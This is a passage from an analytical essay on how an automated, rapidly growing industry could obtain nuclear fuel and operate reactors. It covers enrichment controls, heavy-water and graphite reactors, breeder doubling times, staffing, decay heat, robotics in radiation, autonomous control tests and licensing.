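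An autonomously growing industry would have reason to build more enrichment plants from the design of the first, which these rules are meant to prevent. It could not make the required promises itself, because only governments can. A 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution also requires every country to keep nuclear weapons and related materials from non-state groups. Without state backing, such an industry would need a government's permission to import machines, obtain enriched uranium and operate.

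It could try to develop everything itself, but would have difficulty hiding the project. Zhang used commercial satellite images to identify large Chinese plants and date their construction, even though China publishes no capacity figures. A fuel industry large enough to support a fast-growing reactor fleet would be much easier to find, and governments could cut off its supplies or take over its sites.

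These controls would restrain an industry much less if a nuclear-armed state ran or supported it. The treaty lets the five recognised nuclear-weapon states decide which of their civilian plants to offer for IAEA inspection. According to Zhang, China has offered the Lanzhou and Hanzhong plants, while its third large site, Emeishan, lies outside civilian oversight and is the most likely source of any new uranium for weapons. Russia and China each have their own conversion, enrichment and fabrication plants. A government that controlled such plants could give an automated industry the designs, the machines and trained systems to run them without asking a foreign supplier.

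Even with state backing, enrichment capacity would take time to build. The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and has its own conversion and fuel plants, yet foreign plants did 81% of the enrichment that its reactor owners bought in 2024, and Russia alone did 20%. Congress banned Russian uranium imports that year but allowed exceptions until January 2028, because American and allied plants could not immediately replace the Russian supply. China's enrichment capacity took about six years to double, even though China had the technology and state support and did not need foreign permission.

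## Ways to shorten the fuel chain

An industry that cannot make centrifuges could still run reactors by building ones that use natural uranium, breeding new fuel from uranium-238, or drawing on a stock of finished fuel made elsewhere. Each option adds work or limits, and only natural uranium could keep fueling a fleet that doubles every few years.

### Reactors that need no enrichment

Heavy water and graphite absorb so few neutrons that reactors moderated by them can run on natural uranium. Deuterium, the heavier form of hydrogen in heavy water, absorbs roughly 600 times fewer neutrons than ordinary hydrogen, and the carbon in graphite absorbs about 100 times fewer. Slowing a neutron takes about 35 collisions in heavy water and 115 in graphite, compared with fewer than 20 in ordinary water, so heavy-water and graphite reactors need larger cores.

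Without enrichment, the industry doesn't need uranium hexafluoride or the fluorine to make it. India's main fuel factory, in Hyderabad, refines mine concentrate directly into uranium dioxide.

Most heavy-water reactors also need no large forged pressure vessel. Several hundred zirconium-alloy tubes, each about 10 centimetres across, hold the fuel and carry the hot pressurized coolant through a tank of cooler heavy water. Each tube is narrow enough to hold the pressure with walls a few millimetres thick, and the tank stays at low pressure. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, India chose this design in 1964 partly because its engineers could make the tubes but not a heavy vessel. Operators can also refuel the reactor while it runs, as the magazine Swarajya notes.

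Natural uranium fuel is simple, but a reactor needs a lot of it because it yields only about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, compared with 45,000 for ordinary enriched fuel. A factory that opened at Kota in Rajasthan in May 2026 can make 500 tonnes of fuel and 65 tonnes of zirconium cladding a year, enough for four 700 MWe reactors. That is about 180 tonnes of fuel and 23 tonnes of zirconium per GWe a year, while an ordinary 1 GWe reactor needs 27 tonnes of fuel and 6 tonnes of zirconium alloy.

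Natural-uranium reactors still need less mined uranium, because no uranium-235 is lost in enrichment tails. At the 31% thermal efficiency implied by the IAEA's *Status report 74* (2011) on India's 220 MWe design, a 1 GWe plant would use about 145 tonnes a year, a quarter less than the 195 tonnes for an ordinary reactor. Its first core contains only about 130 tonnes, while making an enriched first core takes 356 tonnes of mined uranium. In a fleet that doubles every year, each GWe added would require about 340 tonnes of uranium instead of 637. The world's identified deposits would then last almost a year longer.

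### The price of heavy water

A gigawatt of heavy-water reactors contains roughly 700 tonnes of heavy water, a little over half of it as moderator and the rest as coolant. Operators need the full amount at the start, but afterwards they only have to replace small losses because the reactors consume almost none of it.

Deuterium makes up about 0.015% of the hydrogen atoms in ordinary water. In the most common large-scale process, water flows down through tall towers while hydrogen sulphide gas rises through it. At about 30°C, deuterium tends to move from the gas into the water, and at about 130°C it tends to move back. A plant that links hot and cold towers can raise the deuterium share to 20% or more, and vacuum distillation then raises it above 99.7%. The towers recover only about a fifth of the deuterium, so each tonne of heavy water requires around 30,000 tonnes of ordinary water. Hydrogen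 sulphide is very poisonous and corrodes steel.

Making heavy water takes a lot of heat. Canadian plants needed about 10 tonnes of steam and 700 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram. At that rate, making enough for a 1 GWe reactor takes more than three months of that reactor's output, while enriching the first core of an ordinary reactor takes half a day's output.

Heavy water made this way would raise a reactor's energy payback time from six weeks to nearly five months. If construction took five years and a tenth of output were reinvested, the fleet would double in 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

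Newer methods need less energy. Several Indian plants extract deuterium from the hydrogen that fertiliser factories use to make ammonia. An industry that made iron with hydrogen could do the same. If it recovered half the deuterium, it would get only enough heavy water for 1 GWe of reactors from every 17 million tonnes of iron. Making all the world's iron this way, at today's output, would yield enough for roughly 80 GWe of new reactors a year. Doubling today's 400 GWe nuclear fleet in a year with heavy-water reactors would take 280,000 tonnes of heavy water. The largest plant ever built, at Bruce in Ontario, could make about 1,600 tonnes a year at its peak.

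### Graphite instead

Graphite needs no isotope separation. Manufacturers bake petroleum coke with pitch, heat it to nearly 3,000°C and remove traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The first reactor at Calder Hall in England used graphite, natural uranium metal and carbon dioxide coolant. It connected to the grid in August 1956, three years after construction began, and produced less than 50 MWe.

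At Wylfa in Wales, the largest British station of this type, each 490 MWe reactor contained about 3,800 tonnes of graphite, or nearly 8,000 tonnes per GWe. Even if graphite took 200 gigajoules per tonne to make, producing that much would take 1.6 petajoules per GWe, less than a tenth of the energy needed for the heavy water. Wylfa also had no forged vessel, because its builders enclosed the core and steam generators in thick concrete held in compression by steel cables.

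The drawback is that such a core has to be large. Each cubic metre produces about a hundredth as much heat as the same volume in a pressurized water reactor, so the plant needs far more structure per kilowatt. Cooling the graphite with water, as at Hanford, makes the core more compact. But in some water-cooled graphite designs the chain reaction speeds up when the water boils, which contributed to the Chernobyl accident.

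### India's long test

India has tried to build a whole nuclear industry around heavy water with little foreign help. Canada helped build India's first heavy-water power reactor, Rajasthan 1, which started up in 1972. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a heavy-water research reactor. Canada withdrew its help, and India remained largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years.

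| Reactor | Gross capacity | First concrete to grid |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 2 | 200 MWe | 12.5 years (1968–1980) |
| Narora 1 | 220 MWe | 12.5 years (1976–1989) |
| Kaiga 3 | 220 MWe | 5 years (2002–2007) |
| Tarapur 4 | 540 MWe | 5 years (2000–2005) |
| Kakrapar 3 | 700 MWe | 10 years (2010–2021) |
| Rajasthan 8 | 700 MWe | Over 15 years so far (since 2011) |

Rajasthan 8 reached criticality on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026), but is not yet connected to the grid.

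By the early 2000s, India could build heavy-water reactors about as fast as China now builds pressurized water reactors. Tarapur 4 reached criticality seven months early, even though it was more than twice the size of earlier Indian designs. India's later 700 MWe reactors were meant to reach criticality in five years but were delayed. The World Nuclear Association attributes the delays to financial constraints, late delivery of steam generators and other equipment by Indian manufacturers, and a 2010 law that made suppliers wary of accident claims. Pressure tubes do not make a reactor slow to build, since China completed a 700 MWe Canadian pressure-tube reactor in 2002 after 53 months.

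India learned to supply nearly the whole fuel chain, including heavy water from seven plants. Its fuel complex is now making steam generator tubes for the next reactors (World Nuclear News' *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects* (2026)). But India could not mine enough uranium. Its ore is poor, at around 0.05% uranium in one of the main mines, and local opposition blocked several new mines. In 2008, its reactors produced only 40% of what they could have, mainly for lack of fuel, and Kaiga 4 started about 30 months late for the same reason. India recovered partly by importing uranium after the trade restrictions ended. By 2015, 14 of its reactors used imported uranium and eight used domestic supplies.

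The two American-built light-water reactors at Tarapur always needed enriched fuel from abroad, and in 2004 Russia temporarily refused to supply more. By contrast, a country with heavy-water reactors could at least respond to a shortage by mining more ore.

Pressure tubes also need replacing once or twice in a reactor's life, and robots would have to do this work in a highly radioactive core. Corrosion and a coolant leak kept the two older Kakrapar reactors shut for about three years each while workers replaced their coolant channels. Kaiga 1 restarted in November 2026 after another long refurbishment (World Nuclear News, *Start-up milestones for Indian plants*, 2026).

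India's nuclear industry grew slowly despite continuous state support. In 1954, Homi Bhabha, the programme's founder, promised 8,000 MWe by 1980. About seventy years after the promise, the total was 7,425 MWe (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). India has shown that a country can reproduce the natural-uranium chain largely by itself, but its record offers little evidence that the chain can double quickly.

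### Breeding new fuel

Breeder reactors would relieve the shortage of uranium itself. They have no moderator, so the neutrons stay fast. A plutonium nucleus split by a fast neutron releases nearly three neutrons. One continues the chain reaction, and the others can turn uranium-238 into more plutonium than the reactor uses. A typical core contains over 20% fissile material, and a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 catches neutrons that escape the core. Nearly all breeders use liquid sodium as coolant, because water would slow the neutrons.

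*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) estimates that breeding could increase the energy from a kilogram of uranium a hundredfold. According to *FBRs* (Aithal, Parthasarathy and Natesan, 2026), India's heavy-water reactors use 0.6% of their uranium, while breeders with repeated recycling could use over 70%. At that level, a fleet of 21,000 GWe would need about 25,000 tonnes of uranium a year, less than half of what mines produced in 2024. Identified deposits would fuel the fleet for about three centuries, compared with two years if it used ordinary reactors.

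Recycling the fuel replaces continuous enrichment, but it requires reprocessing plants that dissolve or melt highly radioactive fuel behind thick shielding, and factories that can handle plutonium. These facilities are no easier to build than enrichment plants.

### How long a breeder takes to double its fuel

A breeder's doubling time is the time it takes to accumulate enough surplus fissile material to start a second, identical reactor:

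D = M/G

Here M is the fissile inventory, including fuel that is cooling, being reprocessed or returning to the reactor. G is the net amount of fissile material gained each year. G depends on the breeding ratio, the amount of fissile material made for each unit destroyed.

Take a 1 GWe breeder with 3.7 tonnes of fissile plutonium in its core, which is the amount per gigawatt that Cochran and colleagues give for planned Indian breeders. Suppose that it destroys 0.9 tonnes of fissile material a year, has a breeding ratio of 1.3 and sends a third of its core for reprocessing each year. If that fuel takes a year to return and 1% of the plutonium is lost in processing, then

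M = 3.7 + 1.2 = 4.9 tonnes

G = 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.01 ≈ 0.26 tonnes a year

D = 4.9/0.26 ≈ 19 years

The same calculation gives very different results for other breeding ratios and recycling times.

| Breeding ratio | Fuel returns after 1 year | Fuel returns after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | about 150 years | about 230 years |
| 1.3 | 19 years | 29 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 17 years |

If a large fleet pools its surplus and starts new reactors as soon as it has enough, growth compounds and these times fall by about 30%.

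At a breeding ratio of 1.05, even the 1% processing loss takes more than a quarter of the yearly gain. *Clinch River Breeder Reactor breeding characteristics*, a 1976 analysis of a planned American breeder, likewise found that losses matter much less once the ratio exceeds 1.2. Published doubling times also differ because researchers count different things. *A Comprehensive Expression for the Doubling Time of Fast Breeder Reactors* (Hardie, Little and Omberg, 1975) traced most of the disagreement between formulas to how they count losses and fuel outside the reactor.

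*Space Solar Power Review Vol 10 Num 2* gives an older estimate of the doubling time, 15 to 20 years, and the European Nuclear Society's *doubling time* gives 8 to 20. Aithal and his co-authors, who work on India's breeders, expect 8 to 10 years, but only with metal fuel, which breeds faster than oxide. The Navhind Times' *India's fast breeder milestone* gives nearly 30 years for the oxide-fuelled breeders India is building now, at breeding ratios of 1.03 to 1.05. That seems too short, since in the calculation above a 30-year doubling time needs a ratio of about 1.2.

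Automation could reduce the time fuel spends outside the reactor, but it cannot make fission release more neutrons. Even if fuel returned to the reactor instantly, the example reactor with a breeding ratio of 1.5 would take more than eight years to double its plutonium. An industry that doubled every year would grow more than 250-fold in that time.

### Starting breeders from outside

A breeder fleet could grow faster if other reactors supplied its first cores. Ordinary spent fuel contains about 1% plutonium, so a 1 GWe light-water reactor takes about 15 years to produce enough to start a breeder of the same size. A heavy-water reactor makes about twice as much plutonium and would take seven or eight years.

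India's Department of Atomic Energy underestimated this constraint when it projected 275 GWe of nuclear power by 2052, mostly from metal-fuelled breeders. Ramana and Suchitra (2009) found in *Slow and stunted* that the plan would use more plutonium than existed. The official method overlooked a lag of about three years between loading plutonium into a reactor and recovering the new plutonium. For breeders based on plutonium from India's heavy-water reactors, Cochran and colleagues report that correcting the error reduced projected capacity from 199 to 78 GWe, or to 34 GWe if fuel took three years to return instead of one.

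The alternative is to start breeders with enriched uranium, as Russia has done. A 1 GWe core with 4 tonnes of uranium-235 at 25% enrichment would take about 860 tonnes of natural uranium and 850,000 SWU. An ordinary reactor in a fleet that doubles every year accounts for only 637 tonnes, including the fuel used during growth, so breeders would need more mined uranium at first. Each would have to run for about two and a half years to make up for the extra uranium used in its first core. The average reactor in such a fleet would be younger than that, so breeding would save uranium mainly after growth had slowed.

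### The breeders running now

India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, a 500 MWe plant at Kalpakkam, reached criticality on 6 April 2026. Construction began in 2004, and the reactor was due in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor*. The government blamed much of the delay on technical problems during commissioning. Nuclear Engineering International reported in the spring that full capacity was some months away, and NucNet found no date for commercial operation.

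Aithal and his colleagues expect two near-copies in 2037–38 and a test reactor for metal fuel in 2035. Although the programme was built for self-reliance, they list parts that India had to import for the prototype, including steel rings more than 5.5 metres across and large inflatable seals that resist radiation. The World Nuclear Association says the plant that will recycle the fuel was commissioned in 2024, while The Navhind Times reports a delay until 2030. Both say it will be able to serve three reactors.

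Russia has the most experience operating breeder reactors. Its 600 MWe breeder has run since 1980, and an 800 MWe successor joined the grid in 2015. At Seversk in Siberia, Russia is building the lead-cooled BREST-OD-300 next to its own fuel plants, which should shorten the time fuel spends outside the reactor. China started its first CFR-600 in late 2023 and was due to bring a second online this year, according to The Navhind Times. Russia supplied the first unit's initial fuel.

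Elsewhere, breeders have mostly been expensive and unreliable. Cochran and colleagues found that demonstration plants typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as comparable water-cooled reactors. The sodium coolant burns in air and reacts violently with water. In 1995, a sodium leak caused a fire at Japan's Monju breeder, which had first reached criticality only the year before. Cochran and colleagues' report was pessimistic about the future of breeders, though the contributor who wrote its chapter on Russia did not share that view.

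### Fuel as an imported part

An industry could stockpile fuel instead of making it. A running 1 GWe reactor needs about 24 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so 2,400 tonnes could run 100 reactors of that size for a year, or one for a century. Today's world fleet uses that much in about three months. Fresh uranium fuel barely decays and should remain usable for decades if it stays dry and undamaged. Plutonium fuel is harder to store because one of its fissile isotopes has a half-life of 14 years.

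Some American submarine reactors run for more than 30 years on a single core, but it contains weapons-grade uranium. A civilian stockpile would use ordinary fuel assemblies, which would fit only the reactor design they were made for. The industry would have to keep building that design or store the uranium in a form it could still make into fuel for other designs.

Growth empties a stockpile quickly because every new reactor needs a first core of about 80 tonnes. If the fleet doubles every D years, each GWe added uses

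80 + 24 × D/ln 2 tonnes

during the growth. For annual doubling, this comes to about 115 tonnes. The table assumes that the initial reactors already have their first cores.

| Stock of enriched uranium | One reactor, no growth | One reactor, doubling yearly | 100 reactors, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 t | 100 years | 4.5 years | 3 months |
| 24,000 t | 1,000 years | 7.7 years | 1.6 years |
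| 240,000 t | 10,000 years | 11 years | 4.5 years |
| 2.4 million t | 100,000 years | 14 years | 7.7 years |

For a fleet that starts with one reactor, each tenfold increase in the stock makes it last only about 3.3 years longer. Slower growth helps more. If the fleet doubled every two years, 2,400 tonnes would last about eight years instead of four and a half.

### A small base and a continent

For a small isolated base that grows little, a fuel stockpile is the best choice. A base that used 100 MWe would need roughly 250 tonnes of enriched uranium for a century, assuming its reactors used fuel as efficiently as large ones. Small reactors would probably need somewhat more natural uranium and higher enrichment. Even so, the base would avoid mines, centrifuges and heavy-water towers, which would be far too large for a few reactors. Its spare pumps, valves and electronics might well run out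 before its fuel did.

A continental industry that kept doubling would soon outgrow any stock. If it could not obtain centrifuges, natural-uranium reactors would suit it best. As a moderator, graphite would take less energy to make than heavy water, but heavy water would allow smaller reactors and has a much longer recent record. If the industry had centrifuges, it would do better to keep enriching uranium, because enrichment uses so little energy. In either case, breeders would become useful once growth slowed and uranium became scarce.

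A stockpile could still give a large industry time to build its first fuel plants. An industry growing from 10 to 80 GWe in three years would need about 8,000 tonnes of enriched uranium, less than the world's reactors now use in a year.

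## Running reactors without people

An industry that had built and fuelled its reactors would still have to replace the people who run them. A 1 GWe light-water reactor employs about 600 people throughout 50 years of operation, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector*. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* gives a similar figure for American plants with two reactors, 0.58 staff per megawatt, or 580 per GWe.

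If robots using one kilowatt each took over all 600 jobs, they would need only 0.06% of the reactor's output. The harder problems are the variety of the work and the heat the fuel keeps producing after shutdown.

### What the staff do

Only a small part of the staff operates the reactor. Singulariki's *Nuclear Electric Power Generation*, a compilation of American labour statistics for 2024, lists 4,310 reactor operators among 37,140 employees (12%), and almost as many security guards. Operators staff the control room day and night and walk round the plant checking pumps and valves. Chemists keep the water pure enough to limit corrosion and, in pressurized water reactors, adjust the dissolved boron that absorbs neutrons. Maintenance crews test and replace equipment, and inspectors look for cracks and thinning pipes.

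Support staff, such as radiation protection specialists, trainers and buyers, make up 30–40% of the operating workforce, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. An industry without people could drop some of this work, including payroll and most radiation protection for workers.

People in the field disagree about how much of the rest is necessary. In *Manning Madness*, Devanney compares a median of 241 staff per plant in the late 1970s with the 732 jobs per GWe that the IAEA counted in 2009, and doubts that the 200 people in "Work Control" at some sites do real work. Vernon, a blogger who has worked at a chemical plant, thinks light-water reactors would need many of their engineers even without regulation. The reactors have hundreds of subsystems, and radiation and reactive water chemistry wear out equipment that would last far longer in a refinery.

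The historical comparison is shaky, because Power Magazine reports that staffing peaked in the 1970s and 1980s at 1,500 or more workers per reactor. American plants also ran at about 60% of capacity then, compared with over 90% in recent years. Better maintenance contributed to that improvement, so robots would probably have to do a lot of maintenance too.

### Refuelling outages

Operators have to shut down a light-water reactor to refuel it. Crews unbolt the reactor vessel's head, flood the space above the vessel with water to block radiation, and use a crane to move the fuel assemblies one at a time. Meanwhile, other crews check steam generator tubes, overhaul the turbine and repair equipment they cannot reach while the reactor runs. A plant often brings in about a thousand temporary workers, who carry out thousands of separate jobs.

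Refuelling alone can take as little as 10 days, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Fall Nuclear Plant Refueling and Maintenance Outage Time is Here*. The whole outage usually takes longer, with the U.S. Energy Information Administration reporting an average of 38 days in 2023 and 34 days in the first seven months of 2024. If robots cut the outage to 15 days, a reactor that refuelled every 18 months would produce about 4% more electricity.

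Refuelling outages often run longer than planned. *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026), a post on a forum for nuclear workers, reports that the 22 American refuelling outages of autumn 2025 averaged 36.4 days instead of the planned 29.4. There were also 38 forced outages that season. By early November 2026, *Fall 2026 Outage Data* (NukeWorker, 2026) had recorded eight sudden reactor shutdowns and six other unplanned outages that autumn. An unstaffed plant would therefore need machines that could find and repair unexpected faults as well as carry out scheduled maintenance.

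### Heat after shutdown

The heat that fission fragments give off after shutdown, called decay heat, falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because some fragments have half-lives of seconds and others of years. For a reactor that has run for T seconds, a common approximation of the share of full power left t seconds after shutdown is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

The table gives rounded values from more detailed calculations, which differ from the formula by up to about 30%. It assumes a 1 GWe reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. The last column shows how much water the heat would boil away if evaporation were the only cooling.

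| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5% | 195 MW | 275 t an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 45 MW | 64 t an hour |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 15 MW | 21 t an hour |
| 1 month | 0.15% | 4.5 MW | 6 t an hour |

By the formula, the reactor would boil away about 700 tonnes of water on the first day and 7,600 tonnes in the first month, roughly the contents of three Olympic swimming pools. Without that water, the fuel overheats. At about 1,200°C, the zirconium tubes react rapidly with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat. At Fukushima's Unit 1, the fuel began to melt within hours of the loss of cooling.

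### How long cooling lasts unattended

Most operating reactors depend on active cooling, which uses powered pumps. If the grid fails, diesel generators start, usually with about a week's fuel on site. If the diesels also fail, batteries can typically run instruments and valves for four to eight hours, while steam from the reactor drives pumps that supply water. The tsunami at Fukushima flooded most of the diesels and much of the electrical equipment.

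Passive designs remove the heat by gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of warm water or air. Their designers give these times without outside power or human action:

| Design | Where the heat goes | Time unattended |
|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | Water from a tank above the steel containment evaporates from its surface | 3 days, then a small pump must refill the tank |
| BWRX-300 | Pools of water above the reactor boil | 7 days |
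| NuScale | A large pool around the reactors boils, then air takes over | No limit |
| HTR-PM | Heat passes through the vessel wall to water panels that circulate naturally | No limit |

In 2023 tests in China, operators cut off the normal cooling of each of the HTR-PM's two reactors while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat. Both reactors shut down and cooled naturally. The cores can cool this way because they produce only about a thirtieth as much heat per cubic metre as the core of a pressurized water reactor, which also makes the plant larger for its output.

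Passive cooling systems have fewer parts but tighter tolerances. Vernon explains that builders of older plants could move a pipe without much trouble because the pumps had power to spare, whereas a small change in the piping can alter natural circulation. Robots that built exactly to a digital design might meet these tolerances better than human crews. But passive cooling only prevents the fuel from overheating, and a person or machine must still repair the plant before it can run again.

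### Machines that already work in radiation

At ordinary plants, machines do some of the work that would expose people to the most radiation. Crawlers with ultrasonic probes inspect vessel welds, and thin probes run through thousands of steam generator tubes. At heavy-water reactors, remote-controlled machines attach to both ends of a pressure tube and exchange the fuel at full power. At JET, a fusion experiment in England that closed in 2023, operators used robotic arms to replace thousands of parts inside the vessel. JET's designers had planned for this kind of maintenance. At power plants, people still set up the machines, bring in parts and free anything that jams.

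Robots can withstand more radiation than people, but the margin is limited. Without treatment, a dose of four or five grays received at once kills about half of the people exposed. Ordinary chips typically fail after a total dose of around 100 grays, and hardened ones may last to 10,000. After the Chernobyl accident, remote-controlled machines broke down on the roof of the damaged building, and more than 3,000 soldiers cleared most of the debris with shovels, working for a minute or two each.

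The clean-up at Fukushima shows how slow robotic work can be in a wrecked plant. Its three melted reactors contain 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). In 15 years, the owner, TEPCO, has removed about 0.9 grams, or a billionth of the total.

Radiation and debris have both stopped robots at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2015, one got stuck after about 10 metres inside Unit 1. In 2017, the camera on a cleaning robot in Unit 2 went dark after about two hours, and a week later debris jammed the next robot before it reached its target. In 2024, camera failures on a sampling device delayed the first sample.

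On 2 October 2026, TEPCO inserted a robotic arm into Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi to cut away rails and cables with water jets and map the interior. *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that this should take about half a year, after which the company expects to collect several grams of fuel debris. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (Kim, 2026) reports that large-scale removal at Unit 3 is due in fiscal 2037. The Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium this year to study robots that AI could control without a human driver.

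Remote work has gone better where the fuel is still intact. Radiation beside the fuel pool at Fukushima's Unit 2 reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). At that level, a worker would reach the usual annual limit of 20 millisieverts in four to seven hours, while an ordinary chip should last two to four years. By mid-August, TEPCO's remote-controlled crane had removed 28 unused assemblies and 7 of the 587 spent ones, according to Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). The company hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2028. At Unit 1, explosion wreckage still blocks access to a pool with 392 spent assemblies (Suzuki, *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, 2026).

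### Automatic control

A reactor can already hold its power steady and shut down without a person at the controls. Sun, Dave and colleagues (2019) describe the automation at most reactors as rudimentary, usually a simple control loop that reads one neutron detector outside the core. Automatic systems in French reactors also make small adjustments to help steady the grid's frequency. All power reactors have a separate protection system that shuts them down if a measurement passes a safety limit.

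Small reactors have run unattended in space. The American SNAP-10A, launched in 1965, produced about 500 watts of electricity for 43 days, until a voltage regulator elsewhere on the spacecraft failed. Nobody could replace the regulator, so the reactor never restarted.

Researchers have tried neural networks for reactor control since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A University of Michigan team (2025) used it to make a simulated microreactor follow changing demand by rotating drums at the edge of the core. In *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026), the Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies tested neural networks on a digital twin (a detailed computer model)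 of a microreactor. The reactor is meant to produce 1 megawatt of heat for 92 years or 10 megawatts for 5.6 years.

In July 2026, the experiments moved to a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, through a cloud service in Virginia. The team first used a conventional control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. The system moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's safety system could override it throughout.

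The test was much easier than running a power plant. PUR-1 produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat, so its decay heat is less than a kilowatt even right after shutdown. It has no turbine, and the test covered steady operation rather than equipment failures.

A related design from Purdue deals with faults more directly (Chatzidakis, 2026). The software first identifies the reactor's state, and fixed rules limit which actions it may consider. It then predicts the result of each action, rejects any that would exceed a safety limit and picks the highest-scoring one left. The main weakness is a shortage of data from abnormal conditions, which limits how well the software can learn to recognise them. Serious failures are rare in real reactors, so most examples have to come from simulations. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for a digital twin of a transportable microreactor, uses trained models only to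 speed up calculations and rank options. The final check uses validated physics models, and people supervise.

Radiant plans a larger test, a 150-hour run of its Kaleidos microreactor. Six days would be long enough to test the controls and cooling, but too short to show the effects of years of wear, which most of a plant's staff spend their time dealing with.

### Licences for sites without staff

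American regulators have started to prepare for unstaffed reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025) distinguishes remote operation, in which people control a plant from elsewhere, from autonomous operation. An autonomous plant would have to run safely and compensate for failures without outside help, even with little or no communication.

In May 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors and similar plants. Under the proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a plant would count as "operator-independent" if its design kept radiation doses from an accident within a set limit without operator action. Devanney, in *Part 57*, gives the limit as 10 millisieverts for anyone outside the site. He concludes that a plant could in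 theory have no staff on site, though he expects regulators to remain slow and cautious. According to Power Magazine, one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

The proposal would also allow a reactor to change its output automatically in response to outside signals, which current American rules forbid. Operators would still need a way to shut the reactor down immediately. At unstaffed sites that use HALEU, the owner would have to check the fuel inventory every six months instead of every year.

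Large reactors could not use this rule, because it would limit each reactor to 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and a 1 GWe core holds about 80 tonnes. The commission was due to finish the rule by 23 November 2026. According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026), it had not done so by late October, when it completed a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order. The staff plan longer-term guidance on remote and autonomous operation for summer 2027.

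### Spent fuel

A 1 GWe reactor discharges about 24 tonnes of spent fuel a year, measured as heavy metal. A year after discharge, each tonne still gives off about 10 kilowatts of heat, which falls to 1 or 2 kilowatts after ten years. Operators usually keep the fuel under several metres of water for at least five years. The water cools the fuel and blocks its radiation, but pumps have to remove heat from the water and replace what evaporates.

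After that, operators can move the fuel to dry casks, sealed steel containers that usually stand inside thick concrete shells. Air flows through the gap between the steel and the concrete and carries away the heat, so a cask needs no power or moving parts. One cask holds about 15 tonnes of fuel, so a 1 GWe reactor fills about three every two years.

A fast-growing industry would have little spent fuel old enough for casks. If the amount of fuel it discharged doubled every year, 97% of its spent fuel would be less than five years old. Nearly all of it would need pools or air-cooled stores built for hotter fuel.

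Putting off permanent disposal would cause few immediate problems. Forty years after discharge, spent fuel is about a thousandth as radioactive as it was initially, which makes it easier to handle. The United States has stored spent fuel at power plants for decades and still has no permanent repository for it. A fleet of 21,000 GWe would discharge about 500,000 tonnes a year, roughly as much as all the world's power reactors have produced so far. Each year's discharge would fill about 34,000 casks, covering roughly a square kilometre.

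The casks of spent fuel would need attention long after the reactors had closed. Salt air can crack stainless steel, and machines would eventually have to inspect the containers and repack the fuel. If the industry collapsed, the most recently used fuel would be the most dangerous, because the pools holding it would lose their cooling and people might not be able to approach them.

### Whether machines would allow lighter plants

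An industry without human workers could expose its machines to more radiation than people would accept, so it could use thinner shielding. To stay below 20 millisieverts in a year of 2,000 working hours, a person needs an average dose rate below 0.01 millisieverts an hour. A robot whose chips could withstand 100 grays over five years could work continuously at about 2.3 milligrays an hour. For gamma rays, a gray and a sievert are roughly equal, so the robot could tolerate about 230 times the dose rate. About 35 centimetres of concrete reduces the most penetrating gamma rays tenfold, so the shielding, which is often about two metres thick around large reactors, could be about 80 centimetres thinner.

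This would save little energy. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, producing all the concrete in a large reactor takes about 0.2 of the 3.1 petajoules needed for construction, so leaving out a third of the concrete would save only about one day of the reactor's output. The steel pressure vessel would have to stay as thick because it holds back the pressure.

Simpler buildings might save more time, since the containment and inner structures take much of the construction time. Microreactors could benefit more than large reactors because they need more shielding per kilowatt. But a plant without a strong containment would still endanger anyone living downwind, so this option depends on whether people live nearby and who could block it.

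### What an accident would cost

An accident at one reactor can also shut down others at the same site. Fukushima's operator permanently closed all six reactors there, with a combined capacity of 4.7 GWe, although two had suffered little damage. But at Chernobyl, operators restarted the three surviving reactors, and the last ran until 2000.

Robots could work on most of the land people had to leave around both plants, because the dose rates there are far too low to damage chips. Dose rates are highest inside the damaged buildings. At 80 grays an hour, about the highest level TEPCO later estimated for Unit 2's containment, an ordinary chip would absorb 100 grays in 75 minutes.

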